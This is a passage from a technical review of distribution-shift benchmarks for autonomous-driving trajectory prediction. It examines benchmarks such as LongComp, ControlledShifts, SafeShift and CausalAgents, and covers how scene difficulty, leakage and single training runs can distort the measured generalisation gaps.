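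Cases that are hard for the filter may be easier for a neural network. A model that receives traffic signals can use a red light to predict the braking car's behaviour, but the filter doesn't receive them. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on the nuScenes dataset, its error, measured by Brier-FDE, was slightly lower on the hard class than on the medium one (4.25 against 4.52). Brier-FDE is the FDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the model's confidence in its best candidate trajectory.

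### New pairs and new contexts

LongComp has two tests. In the closed-world test, the model has trained on both contexts of every held-out pair, but never on the two together. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts never appears in training.

The grid below shows how this works with four invented contexts of each kind. The split holds out "turning at a junction" and "car crossing" because they have the highest Kalman difficulty.

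| Ego context | Nobody near | Car ahead | Car alongside | Car crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | seen | seen | seen | open-world only |
| Gentle bend | seen | seen | seen | open-world only |
| Near a stop sign | seen | seen | seen | both tests |
| Turning at a junction | open-world only | open-world only | both tests | both tests |

The open-world test holds out the entire bottom row and right-hand column, so the model trains on no junction turns and no crossing cars. The closed-world test returns junction turns on empty roads and crossing cars on straight roads to the training data, but the model still never trains on a junction turn with a car crossing. In LongComp's own grid, Stoler and colleagues repeat the procedure with the next most difficult contexts until the test set is large enough.

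In both tests, the average Kalman difficulty is about 20% higher in the held-out set than in the validation set. Because the increase is similar, if error rises more on the open-world test, it is less likely that this is because its agents were harder to predict. However, two sets can have the same average difficulty and still contain very different cases.

To keep easy cases from dominating the results, Stoler and colleagues calculate the error separately for each difficulty class, then average across the classes. If 90% of cases were easy with an error of 2 m, 8% medium with 5 m and 2% hard with 8 m, the ordinary average would be 2.4 m, while the average across classes would be 5 m. This is one reason the errors below are larger than those for MTR in other experiments. Another is probably that the model here has only 2.5 million parameters.

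### Results on LongComp

| Test | Measure | Seen | Held out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | ADE | 2.11 m | 2.11 m | +0.2% |
| Closed-world | FDE | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | +7.8% |
| Closed-world | Brier-FDE | 5.12 | 5.47 | +6.9% |
| Open-world | ADE | 1.97 m | 2.12 m | +7.8% |
| Open-world | FDE | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | +19.0% |
| Open-world | Brier-FDE | 4.82 | 5.65 | +17.4% |

Error rises by an average of 5.0% across the three measures in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. These averages give extra weight to endpoint error, because Brier-FDE is mostly FDE. With only ADE and FDE, the averages would be 4.0% and 13.4%.

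Stoler and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two tests clearly shows the effect of their composition. ADE hardly rose in the closed-world test. The direction of the difference makes sense, because a model can combine some of what it has learned separately about junction turns and crossing cars, but has less to combine if it has never trained on a junction turn.

The size of the difference is less certain because the two tests have different starting points. The seen FDE was 4.63 m in the closed-world test and 4.33 m in the open-world test, probably because removing the hardest contexts entirely leaves an easier seen set. The held-out errors were closer, at 4.99 m and 5.15 m. FDE rose by 0.46 m more from the seen to the held-out set in the open-world test, and 0.30 m of that comes from the lower seen error. Compared with the closed-world seen error of 4.63 m, the open-world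 held-out error would be 11% higher instead of 19%.

The held-out sets also contain different agents, so although the results suggest that new contexts are harder for MTR than new pairs of familiar contexts, they don't establish by how much. A fairer comparison would test two models on the same junction turns with crossing cars, one trained on data that includes each context separately and the other on data that includes neither.

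### Are the two contexts really separate?

Stoler and colleagues describe the ego and social axes as explicitly disentangled. They calculated the two descriptions separately, but this does not make the underlying causes independent, because a single action by one driver can change both descriptions. If a car follows another at 10 m/s and then accelerates to 15 m/s while the car ahead keeps its speed, the ego context changes because it includes the following car's own speed. The social context also changes because it includes the closing speed, which rises from 0 to 5 m/s.

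The social context can also influence the ego context. A driver may brake because a pedestrian steps into the road, and the braking is then part of the ego context although its cause is social. Some pairs of ego and social contexts will therefore be much more common than others, and holding out a difficult ego context may also remove most examples of the social contexts that usually accompany it. A table of how often each of the 121 pairs occurs would show how serious this problem is, but LongComp doesn't include one.

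Two labels are more informative than one safety score because they let an engineer compare the error on a new pair of contexts with the errors on other pairs that include one of those contexts. But the engineer can't tell from a high error on one pair whether the lane, the speed limit or the approach to a crosswalk was responsible, because the ego context includes all three.

### Editing a scene instead of selecting scenes

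Researchers can also change one part of a recorded scene and leave the rest unchanged. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deletes road users that had no influence on the ego vehicle. A good model's prediction for the ego vehicle should stay the same.

To find out which road users mattered, human labellers watched 20-second segments from Waymo's validation data and marked every agent whose presence would affect a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any of them marked it. This rule was deliberately cautious, because deleting an agent that mattered would make the test unfair. Of the causal agents, 24% had been marked by only one labeller. Even so, an average of just 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. The causal agents were also closer to the ego vehicle, averaging 28 m away compared with 49 m for all agents.

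Roelofs and colleagues then tested six versions of three prediction models on the same scenes, with and without the non-causal agents. Without those agents, the mean minFDE rose by 0.5% to 8.5%. The overlap rate, Waymo's measure of collisions, changed by −0.5% to +7%.

The paper's best-known figure, a 25 to 38% change in minADE, is the average size of the change in each scene, whether the error rose or fell, so the average error can rise by much less. If the error is 0.4 m in two scenes, and deleting agents raises one to 0.5 m and lowers the other to 0.3 m, the average change is 0.1 m, or 25%, but the average error stays the same. For one of the models, the error fell in 43% of the scenes after the deletion. The figure shows that the models' predictions depend on agents that should be irrelevant, but the effect on their average accuracy is small.

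The change in minADE depends heavily on how many agents are deleted. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all non-causal agents, minADE changed by an average of 0.131 m per scene. It changed by only 0.051 m when they deleted as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, and by 0.145 m when they deleted the causal agents. One explanation they offer is that scenes with very few agents are rare in the training data. A model might then be reacting to how empty the edited scene is rather than to the loss of any particular road user.

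### Agents that matter only indirectly or together

The test depends on the labels being right. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the CausalAgents labels miss indirect influence. For example, a slow pedestrian may force a second to step aside into the path of a third. The third responds only to the second, but would have walked on undisturbed without the first. The CausalAgents instructions did not require labellers to follow such chains. In a queue of five cars, labellers needed to mark only the car directly in front of the ego vehicle.

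Agents can also matter together when none of them matters alone. If two pedestrians are standing in a car's path, the car still has to stop if either one is removed, but it can drive on if both are. Rahimi and colleagues checked this with ORCA, a program that simulates people avoiding each other, because a simulation can rerun the same scene without some of its agents. When they removed more than two supposedly non-causal neighbours, the simulated person often took a different path.

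In a recorded scene, nobody knows what the ego vehicle would have done without the deleted agents, so the score still compares the prediction with the original path. A model that correctly predicted a different response would score worse.

Rahimi and colleagues also used their simulations to test how well recent models estimate the influence of each neighbour. The models made errors roughly ten times smaller for non-causal agents than for causal ones, and tended to underestimate indirect influence. In these simulations, attending to irrelevant agents was a smaller problem than overlooking relevant ones.

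### BackgroundAgents changes two things at once

The BackgroundAgents benchmark in ControlledShifts combines such deletions with a re-split. Its characterisation function counts the background agents in each scene, which are those the CausalAgents labellers did not mark. Navarro and colleagues hold out the 15% of scenes with the most background agents and delete these agents. The remaining 85% keep all their agents and supply the training and validation data.

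The held-out scenes therefore differ from the validation scenes in two ways. They come from more crowded places, and they have lost their background agents.

| | All agents present | Background agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Less crowded scenes | Validation set | Not tested |
| Most crowded scenes | Not tested | Held-out set |

Comparing the cells in the top row would measure the effect of deleting agents, and comparing those in the left column would measure the effect of crowded places. BackgroundAgents compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so its results combine both effects.

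| Model | Seen minFDE | Held-out minFDE | Change in minFDE | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 m | 12.76 m | +12.3% | −12.5% |
| AutoBot | 2.63 m | 3.34 m | +27.4% | +12.4% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 m | 5.45 m | +23.2% | −33.7% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | +21.3% | −36.8% |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.93 m | +21.3% | −39.1% |
| Mean of the changes | | | +21.1% | −21.9% |

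The Naive model gives some evidence about the missing cells. It receives only the ego vehicle's past, so deleting other agents cannot affect its predictions. Its minFDE still rose by 12.3%, which must come from the choice of scenes. The ego vehicle may, for example, stop and start more often in crowded places. The average rise for the four transformers was 23.3%, so the harder scenes could account for around half of it. This is only a rough estimate, because the same scenes may raise the error more or less for a model that receives the map and the other agents.

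The remaining rise may not come from removing distractions either. Navarro and colleagues report that the seen and held-out scenes have similar numbers of relevant agents, so removing the background agents leaves the test scenes emptier than the training scenes. An appendix to the paper describes the benchmark as exposing models to scenes dense with irrelevant agents, but those agents have been removed from the test scenes. BackgroundAgents therefore tests whether a model trained on scenes with irrelevant agents still performs well without them.

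The collision rate probably fell because collisions with deleted agents can no longer happen, and crowded scenes lose the most agents. Suppose a predicted path has an independent 1% chance of touching each of twelve nearby agents. It will touch at least one in 11% of cases. If ten of the twelve are background agents and the benchmark deletes them, the figure falls to 2%, although the prediction is the same.

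AutoBot's collision rate, however, rose from 0.023 to 0.026. Its predictions must have worsened enough to outweigh the smaller number of agents to hit. Its rate was still the lowest of the five models, as it was on EgoSafeShift.

### Why low overlap doesn't prove separate causes

Navarro and colleagues argue that their three benchmarks test distinct conditions because their held-out sets have few scenes in common. They measure this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared scenes by the number of scenes in the two sets combined:

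J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index is 1% for BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift, and 9% for Environments with either of the others.

These figures are low mainly because each set contains only 15% of the scenes. Two random draws of this size would have an index of about 8%. Navarro and colleagues report an index of 8% between the uniform test set and each of the three benchmarks. The uniform set is a random sample that isolates no property, yet it overlaps with the others as little as Environments does.

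The 1% overlap is well below chance because the most crowded scenes rarely have high safety scores. The two properties are therefore inversely related rather than independent.

Two held-out sets can be difficult for the same reason even if they have no scenes in common. For example, if one benchmark held out the fastest scenes recorded on Mondays and another held out the fastest recorded on Tuesdays, both would test fast driving. Comparing the held-out sets on properties such as speed, curvature and the number of pedestrians would be more informative than counting shared scenes.

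### Changing one factor at a time in simulation

With a simulator, researchers can vary the conditions more systematically. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, described each driving environment by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other agents were cars or animals. They trained planners that steer from camera images, then tested them with exactly one, two or three factors changed. The tests were closed-loop and used VISTA, a simulator that creates new camera views from recorded drives.

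The results below are success rates in per cent for one planner trained only on rural roads in dry summer daylight. The planner uses image features from BLIP-2, a large model trained on images and text.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Urban | 60.6 | 84.8 |

Darkness alone lowered the planner's success rate by 7.9 points, and urban surroundings alone lowered it by 39.4. In a city at night, the success rate was 84.8%, well above the 52.7% expected if the two effects added up. Darkness made the planner worse on rural roads but better in the city, so no single figure describes its effect.

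Mallak and Maalouf found a similar pattern when they averaged across models. The success rate fell by 31% when the surroundings changed to urban, by 31% when day changed to night, and by 29% when both changed. They suggest that city lighting may make important edges visible again. Another possible explanation is that the night-time city drives were recorded on easier streets than the daytime ones, in which case the simulator changed the road along with the light.

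Other combinations were much worse than their parts. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success by 81%. But only a planner trained on spring drives can show this drop, and the spring-trained planner was the weakest of the three compared, which were trained under different conditions. Some of the 81% may therefore reflect that planner rather than the combination of season and darkness.

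Even if a re-split of a driving dataset varied only the number of agents, it would measure the effect of crowding only at the speeds and on the kinds of road in that dataset. On a faster road, the same number of extra agents could have a larger or smaller effect.

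## How much of the measured drop is caused by the shift?

A model's error can rise on held-out scenes because it never trained on anything like them, or because the scenes are harder for any model to predict. Only the first is a failure to generalise. The generalisation gap includes both effects, so a 20% rise in error could be due to unfamiliar traffic, harder traffic, or a mix of the two.

### Comparing with a model that has trained on similar scenes

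Separating the two causes takes a second model. The restricted model is the usual one, which trains only on the seen set. The matched model has the same design and the same number of training scenes, but some of those scenes are of the held-out kind. If E(model, scenes) is a model's error on a set of scenes, then

gap = [E(restricted, held-out) − E(matched, held-out)] + [E(matched, held-out) − E(restricted, seen)].

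The first bracket is the training effect. Both of its errors are measured on the same test scenes, so the difficulty of the scenes cancels out. The second bracket is the difficulty effect, which remains even after a model has been trained on similar scenes.

In the earlier example of sharp bends, minFDE rose by 25%, from 2.0 m on the validation set to 2.5 m on the held-out set. If a matched model has an error of 2.4 m on the held-out bends, the training effect is 0.1 m and the difficulty effect is 0.4 m, so collecting more sharp bends would reduce the error only slightly. If the matched model's error is 2.1 m, the same 25% gap consists of a training effect of 0.4 m and a difficulty effect of 0.1 m, so more data would help a lot.

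WILDS, a collection of distribution-shift benchmarks published by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, describes several baselines of this kind, including a model trained on data from the test distribution and a model trained on a mixture of the training and test distributions. The mixture is more practical for driving data because the held-out part is usually small. ControlledShifts has about 31,500 training scenes and 6,750 held-out scenes per benchmark. Its developers could use half of the held-out scenes to replace the same number of ordinary training scenes, then test the original and mixed-data models on the other half.

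A model trained on a uniform split is already close to a matched model, since its training data contains every kind of scene in its natural proportion. SafeShift and ControlledShifts both include such a model, but the published errors are for randomly chosen test scenes and not for the held-out ones. For two of the three ControlledShifts benchmarks, the missing comparison would require no further training. The 8% Jaccard index between the uniform test set and each held-out set implies that they have about 1,000 scenes in common. Neither model trained on those scenes, so the difference between their errors there would be an estimate of the training effect. (BackgroundAgents would also require deleting the same agents for both models.)

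*Don't Test Where You Trained* made this kind of comparison by testing two versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) made a similar one, but instead of re-splitting a dataset, it altered the models' inputs by removing road information, delaying the detection of agents or adding noise. Errors rose by up to 1,444.8%, but only by up to 87.5% when the models had trained with similar disturbances. If both figures were for the same model and measure, about 94% of the rise would be a training effect. However, they are maxima and could come from different models.

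### Collisions in the recordings themselves

For SafeShift, Stoler and colleagues also calculated the collision rate of the recorded trajectories, which provides a partial check on difficulty. Their code does this by replacing each agent's predicted future with the recorded one. No model is involved, so any change in this rate must come from the scenes.

| Trajectories | Seen | Held out | Change |
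|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.005 | 0.017 | +240% |
| MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 | +127% |
| MTR minus recorded | 0.039 | 0.083 | +113% |
| MTR divided by recorded | 8.8 | 5.9 | −33% |

Subtracting the recorded rate treats it as a fixed background that affects every prediction equally. Under that assumption, MTR's own collisions more than doubled, and the correction hardly changes the result. Dividing by the recorded rate assumes that tight traffic multiplies all collision rates by the same factor. Under that assumption, MTR did better relative to the recordings in the held-out scenes than in the seen ones. Rounding cannot explain the fall in the ratio, because the seen ratio must be at least 7.9 and the held-out ratio at most about 6.1. The figures for A-VRNN are similar. Its difference rises from 0.037 to 0.082, and its ratio falls from 8.4 to 5.8.

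Neither subtracting the recorded collision rate nor dividing by it isolates the training effect. Suppose every prediction is exactly 1 m too far to the left. If another road user is in that position for 4% of recorded paths in calm traffic and 8% in dense traffic, the model's collision rate doubles even though its predictions are no worse. Subtraction would treat the extra four percentage points as new mistakes. Division is also unreliable, because the recorded rate probably consists of close passes and small position errors, and there is no reason to expect these to grow in proportion to a model's collisions.

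The results on the uniform split allow a different check. SafeShift's seen set is 80% of the dataset and its held-out set 20%, so the restricted MTR's collision rate over the whole dataset is roughly

0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.055.

The MTR trained on the uniform split had a rate of 0.061 to 0.062. The restricted model's overall rate is about 10% lower, but it should be higher if training without risky scenes had made MTR much worse at them. The same calculation for the recorded trajectories gives 0.0074, compared with 0.008 to 0.009 on the uniform split. This is too low by a similar proportion, so the shortfall probably comes from rounding and from averaging over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

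The published figures therefore show no sign that the missing scenes raised MTR's collision rate, and most of the 127% may be because the held-out scenes are harder. But this check is not very sensitive. A training effect of 0.02 in the held-out scenes would raise the overall rate by only 0.004, or about 7%, which could easily go unnoticed in these numbers.

### Selecting scenes by the past or by the future

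Part of the difficulty effect can come from the selection itself. Let x be everything the model receives as input and y the future it has to predict. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of futures in the held-out set is

p(y | x, held out) = p(y | x) × P(held out | x, y) / P(held out | x).

If the splitting rule uses only x, knowing the recorded future y does not change the chance that a scene is held out, so the fraction equals 1. If the rule also uses y, the fraction is larger than 1 for some futures and smaller for others, which produces the conditional shift described earlier.

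Suppose 100 cars approach a crosswalk in exactly the same way, and then 10 brake hard and 90 drive on. Suppose also that a split based on a score of their recorded futures puts 8 of the braking cars and 9 of the others in the held-out set. Braking cars then make up 8 of the 17 held-out cars (47%) and 2 of the 83 cars in the seen set (2.4%).

The next table shows how this affects a model that always includes both futures among its predictions and has learned their frequencies perfectly. The penalty is the confidence term of Brier-FDE, (1 − p)², averaged over the cars.

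| Training data | Confidence in braking | Penalty on seen set | Penalty on held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen set | 2.4% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| All 100 cars | 10% | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Held-out set | 47% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For the model trained on the seen set, the penalty rises from 0.02 on that set to 0.45 on the held-out set. Only 0.06 of this comes from training on the seen set alone, because the model trained on all 100 cars still has a penalty of 0.39 on the held-out set. The best possible predictor for the held-out set can't get below 0.25. On a real road, where nobody has selected the cars, the right confidence is 10%, but a model with that confidence scores badly on this test.

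This kind of selection affects displacement errors less. With six candidates, a model can predict both braking and driving on, and minFDE uses whichever is closer to the recorded future. But if the selected futures are unusual in ways that no candidate covers, displacement errors rise too. This may be why MTR's displacement error rose when SafeShift's score used only recorded futures but not when it used only constant-speed futures, although a difference of a few centimetres between single training runs is weak evidence.

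One way to classify a split is to ask whether two scenes with identical inputs but different futures would always fall on the same side of it.

| Split | What decides the side | Always the same side? |
|---|---|---|
| CARNOVEL | Road layout | Yes |
| Environments | Map | Yes, for models that receive the map |
| LongComp | Contexts based on past motion and the map | Yes |
| SafeShift, constant-speed score only | Past motion and the map | Almost always |
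| SafeShift, full score | Recorded and constant-speed futures | No |
| EgoSafeShift | A newer version of the SafeShift score | No, if it uses recorded futures as SafeShift does |
| BackgroundAgents | Labels from people who watched whole recordings | Not necessarily |
| argoverse-shift | 21 map and trajectory features | Unclear, as the features may include the future |

Unlike SafeShift, LongComp makes the held-out inputs harder without changing which futures follow from them. It chooses the held-out contexts by Kalman difficulty, which depends on what agents did next, but it averages this difficulty over all the agents in a context and holds out whole contexts. Which side of the split an agent falls on therefore depends on its own past, and its future has almost no influence.

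The entry for Environments is conditional because x must be what the model receives, and the Naive baseline doesn't receive the map. A car travelling at 10 metres per second may be about to turn in a dense street network, but will probably continue straight in a corridor. Naive receives the same input in both cases, so selecting by map changes the distribution of futures given the past for Naive, but not for a model that can read the map.

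### The quality and stability scores in ControlledShifts

ControlledShifts comes with two summary scores. Quality compares a model with Naive, and stability compares it with its own results on the uniform split. Both use five measures: Brier-FDE, minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate. The following formulas reproduce the published scores to within rounding:

quality = (1/5) Σₘ √[(nₘ / eₘ) × (nₘ′ / eₘ′)]

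stability = (1/5) Σₘ √[(uₘ / eₘ) × (uₘ′ / eₘ′)].

Here eₘ is the model's result for measure m on the seen validation set, and eₘ′ is its result on the held-out set. Naive's results on the same two sets are nₘ and nₘ′, and the model's results on the uniform validation and test sets are uₘ and uₘ′. Lower results are better for all five measures, so higher scores are better. Naive always has a quality of 1, and every model has a stability of 1 on the uniform split.

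MTR's stability on Environments, for example, comes from these figures:

| Measure | Uniform validation | Uniform test | Seen | Held out | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-FDE | 3.839 | 3.841 | 3.769 | 4.045 | 0.983 |
| minFDE | 3.316 m | 3.323 m | 3.240 m | 3.486 m | 0.988 |
| minADE | 1.210 m | 1.209 m | 1.205 m | 1.321 m | 0.959 |
| Miss rate | 0.424 | 0.428 | 0.407 | 0.439 | 1.008 |
| Collision rate | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 1.101 |
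| Mean | | | | | 1.008 |

MTR's published stability is 1.009. A value above 1 seems to mean that MTR performed slightly better under the shift than without it, although its minFDE was 7.6% higher on the held-out roads than on the seen ones. The mean is above 1 only because it includes the collision rate, and would otherwise be 0.984. On Environments, a lower collision rate probably reflects emptier roads.

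Stability also depends on the seen set as much as on the held-out set, so a good result on easy seen scenes can offset a bad one on the held-out scenes. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's minFDE rose by 11.5% from the seen to the held-out set, but its stability was 1.033. Its minFDE was 2.11 m on the seen set, well below the 2.31 m on the uniform validation set, and 2.36 m on the held-out set, only about 1% above the 2.33 m on the uniform test set.

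Using the uniform split as a reference does not remove the difficulty effect either. Its test scenes differ from those in the held-out set and may be easier or harder regardless of the training data. A matched comparison would test models with different training data on the same scenes, whereas stability compares results that differ in both training data and test scenes.

Scene difficulty affects quality a little less, because Naive and the other model are tested on the same scenes. If both models' errors double, the ratio stays the same. But scenes can become harder for one model and easier for another. Naive's endpoint error fell on the held-out corridors, so the other models' quality would have dropped there even if their own errors had not changed.

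### One training run per result

Both scores also depend on how well each training run went. Naive's errors were much lower on both parts of Environments than on the uniform split. This difference must come from training, not from the scenes. The two Naive models may differ because they started from different random parameters, or because one run stopped too early.

This strongly affects the conclusion about stability. ControlledShifts reports that each of the four transformers degrades more than Naive under distribution shift. The last two columns of the table below are simple averages of the published scores.

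| Model | Background-Agents | EgoSafeShift | Environments | Mean of three | Mean without Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.954 | 0.954 | 1.194 | 1.034 | 0.954 |
| AutoBot | 0.824 | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.843 | 0.806 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.915 | 1.016 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.966 |
| Wayformer | 0.917 | 1.033 | 0.888 | 0.946 | 0.975 |
| MTR | 0.991 | 0.969 | 1.009 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Naive ranks first only because of its 1.194 on Environments, which comes from the unexplained difference between two runs. Without that benchmark, it ranks below every transformer except AutoBot. The same run also lowers every other model's quality on Environments, because quality measures their errors against Naive's.

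Naive is the most extreme case, but there are others. The table below combines each model's seen and held-out minFDE, weighted 85 to 15, into an estimate for the whole dataset. It leaves out BackgroundAgents, which changes the scenes themselves.

| Model | Uniform | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.58 m | 11.01 m | 7.99 m |
| AutoBot | 2.52 m | 2.85 m | 2.67 m |
| SceneTransformer | 4.28 m | 3.88 m | 3.98 m |
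| Wayformer | 2.31 m | 2.15 m | 2.75 m |
| MTR | 3.32 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

If the shift were the only difference between the runs, the figures in each row would be almost equal. Even a training effect of 13% on the held-out scenes would raise the overall figure by only about 2%, because those scenes are 15% of the dataset. The actual differences from the uniform column range from −25% to +19%. SceneTransformer had a lower overall error in both runs that left out part of the data, which the shift cannot explain.

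Similarly, in *SafeShift*, A-VRNN's final displacement error was 4.63 m on the uniform validation set but 5.26 m on the seen set of the safety split, which should be easier because it leaves out the riskiest scenes. The choice of scenes doesn't explain the higher error, so chance in training is a likely cause.

Gaps within a single run are easier to distinguish from chance. On the uniform split, minFDE for the five ControlledShifts models changed by −0.7% to +1.3% from validation to test, so gaps of 8% or more are clearly larger than the differences between two random sets of scenes. A second run could still produce a different gap, because models from two runs can have the same validation error and still make different predictions for scenes that neither was trained on.

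Repetition is even more important for estimating the training effect, because the estimate compares two separately trained models. If the error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between single runs of the two models has a standard error of about 7%. Five runs of each model would reduce this to about 3%, and 20 runs to 1.6%.

### Overlapping windows from one recording

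A gap can also be wrong because of leakage, which occurs when information about the validation or test scenes reaches the model during training. Waymo's *Motion* documentation page lists 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each, which Waymo cuts into nine-second windows with varying overlap. Two windows that start two and six seconds into the same recording share about five seconds. A model trained on the first window has already been trained on all of the input for the second, and on the first four of the eight seconds it will have to predict.

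Waymo's own split keeps everything that one vehicle recorded in a day in the same set, so windows from one recording can't appear in both training and test data. Re-splitting the data can remove this protection. The instructions for Stoler and colleagues' code describe a new uniform split of Waymo's original training and validation data, and do not mention keeping windows from one recording together.

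Overlap is also likely in ControlledShifts. BackgroundAgents depends on the CausalAgents labels, which come from Waymo's validation data, so the suite's roughly 45,000 scenarios probably come from that data too. Waymo's validation data should contain about 15,500 recordings, 15% of the total, so each recording would supply about three scenarios. Each scenario is a nine-second window, and three of these can't fit into a 20-second recording without overlapping. If all three windows from a recording are in the seen set and the software assigns each one independently, a window in the suite's validation set has a 97% chance of having at least one of the other two in the training set.

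This kind of leakage would inflate the gap. Windows from one recording show nearly the same map, so Environments will usually place them all on the same side. The validation set then shares recordings with the training set, while the held-out set shares hardly any. Suppose the error is 2.5 m on the held-out set and would be 2.2 m on new scenes of the seen kind, but leakage lowers the validation error to 2.0 m. The measured gap is then 25%, while the true gap is 14%. The problem doesn't show up in the uniform control, because its validation and test sets overlap equally with the training set, so the gap between them stays near zero.

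Splitting a dataset by safety score may separate windows that splitting by map location would keep together. If a near miss happens late in a recording, a late window may score highly and be held out, while an earlier, calm window stays in the training set. The model then trains on the same street and cars that appear in the held-out window, which makes that window easier and the measured drop smaller.

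Keeping windows from the same recording together takes some effort, because Waymo's documented format identifies each scenario but not the recording it came from. The timestamps also start at zero, and the origin of the coordinates changes from scene to scene. Still, Navarro and colleagues drew 5,000 scenarios that did not overlap in time from each dataset for their scoring toolkit.

Many Argoverse segments must also overlap, because Ettinger and colleagues list 324,000 segments of five seconds, which would come to 450 hours, but give the dataset's total length as 320 hours. If Ye and colleagues randomly divided the seen domains of argoverse-shift into training and validation records, some validation records will overlap with training records. This could partly explain why their nearest-neighbour method did so well on the seen domains.

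### Shared scenes and shared places

LongComp divides agents instead of scenes. Stoler and colleagues chose this because two agents in the same scene can be in very different contexts. As a result, one of them may be in the training set and the other in the test set. When the model trains on the first agent, its input includes the second agent's past motion. The first agent's future can also reveal something about the second's. For example, if the first car in a queue stays still for eight seconds, so does the car behind it. A training method that also rewards the model for predicting neighbouring agents would use the second agent's future directly.

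Stoler and colleagues did guard against another form of leakage. Their improved version of MTR takes compressed descriptions of each agent's contexts as an extra input, so they retrained the autoencoders that produce these descriptions on the training data alone.

LongComp defines contexts using only the 1.1 seconds before the prediction starts, which limits what it can hold out. A car that is still approaching a junction may belong to a seen context, even though its recorded future includes the whole turn. The model can therefore learn what turns look like even if "turning at a junction" is a held-out context. This makes the held-out contexts less unfamiliar than their names suggest, although it isn't leakage between individual agents.

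The training and validation sets can share places even when they share no recordings. Two vehicles may pass the same junction on different days, and a random division will often put one recording in the training set and the other in the validation set. On Environments, the two recordings will usually be on the same side because their maps are similar. The held-out roads are then new places as well as new layouts, while most validation roads are in places the model was trained on. Some of the 13% rise in minFDE could therefore come from testing the model in new places. Waymo's changing coordinates hide where a scene was recorded, so researchers would have to match the shapes of the maps to find out how often the sets share places.

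CARNOVEL has neither problem, because the simulator generates every test drive afresh on roads that the training town doesn't have.

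## Do methods that help on one split help on others?

Three of the papers that introduced these splits also proposed a remedy for the drop in performance. Ye and colleagues changed the coordinates in which a model makes its predictions. Stoler and colleagues changed how they trained their models in *SafeShift* and added parts to MTR in *LongComp*. Each remedy lowered errors or collisions on the split it was designed for. Only *SafeShift* also tested a remedy designed for a different split, and that remedy did not help.

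### Frenet normalisation

Frenet coordinates give an agent's position as its distance along a lane's centreline and its sideways offset from that line. Ye and colleagues convert each agent's past positions into these coordinates, use a model to predict in them, and convert the predictions back into map positions.

They first choose a reference centreline, because several may cross at a junction. For each candidate, they calculate the average distance between the line and the agent's past positions. They then shift the line to pass through the agent's current position and recalculate the average, which compares shape instead of closeness. The line with the highest sum of the two reciprocals becomes the reference. For example, if a car has begun a left turn, the two averages might be 0.5 m and 0.2 m for the turning lane, and 2 m and 1 m for the lane straight ahead. The sums are 1/0.5 + 1/0.2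 = 7 and 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5, so the turning lane is chosen. Before the car starts to turn, the two lines may still coincide, and its past motion can't show which one is right.

The next step is to find the closest point on the chosen line. For example, with positions in metres forward and to the left, a lane might start at (0, 0) and bend left with a radius of 20 m, so that the centre of the bend is at (0, 20). A car at (18.19, 9.5) is √(18.19² + 10.5²) = 21 m from that centre, so it is 1 m outside the centreline. It has gone 60° around the bend, which is 20 × π/3 = 20.9 m along the centreline. Its Frenet coordinates are therefore 20.9 m along the lane and −1 m to the side, if offsets to the right are negative.

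The table shows where a car with the same Frenet coordinates would be on two other roads.

| Road | Position on the map | Frenet coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | (20.9, −1.0) | (20.9, −1.0) |
| Bend with 50 m radius | (20.7, 3.4) | (20.9, −1.0) |
| Bend with 20 m radius | (18.2, 9.5) | (20.9, −1.0) |

The coordinates no longer depend on the shape of the road, but differences in driving remain. At 10 metres per second, a car's sideways acceleration is 2 m/s² on the 50 m bend and 5 m/s² on the 20 m bend, so most drivers would slow down for the sharper bend and cover less distance along the lane in the same time.

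On argoverse-shift, the method reduced the rise in minADE for all five models. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original model and the second is for the version with Frenet coordinates.

| Model | Seen minADE | Held-out minADE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 → 0.83 m | 1.97 → 1.00 m | 210% → 21% |
| LSTM | 2.09 → 2.09 m | 2.26 → 2.11 m | 8.4% → 0.7% |
| WIMP | 0.75 → 0.76 m | 0.83 → 0.77 m | 10.7% → 1.6% |
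| LaneGCN | 0.72 → 0.72 m | 0.77 → 0.73 m | 7.0% → 1.6% |
| HiVT | 0.76 → 0.78 m | 0.86 → 0.79 m | 12.5% → 1.6% |

Ye and colleagues report a slight loss of accuracy on the seen domains, which they consider necessary for better generalisation. The loss is slight for the neural networks, but the nearest-neighbour method's error on those domains rose by 31%. HiVT's error rose by 1.1 cm on the seen domains and fell by 7.1 cm on the held-out ones, so its overall error would fall if more than about 14% of traffic resembled the held-out domains.

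### The same method on a safety split

Stoler and colleagues tested Frenet normalisation on their own safety split. On the held-out scenes, MTR's collision rate fell from 0.100 to 0.099, while A-VRNN's rose from 0.099 to 0.103. A-VRNN's FDE also rose, from 5.55 to 5.73 m.

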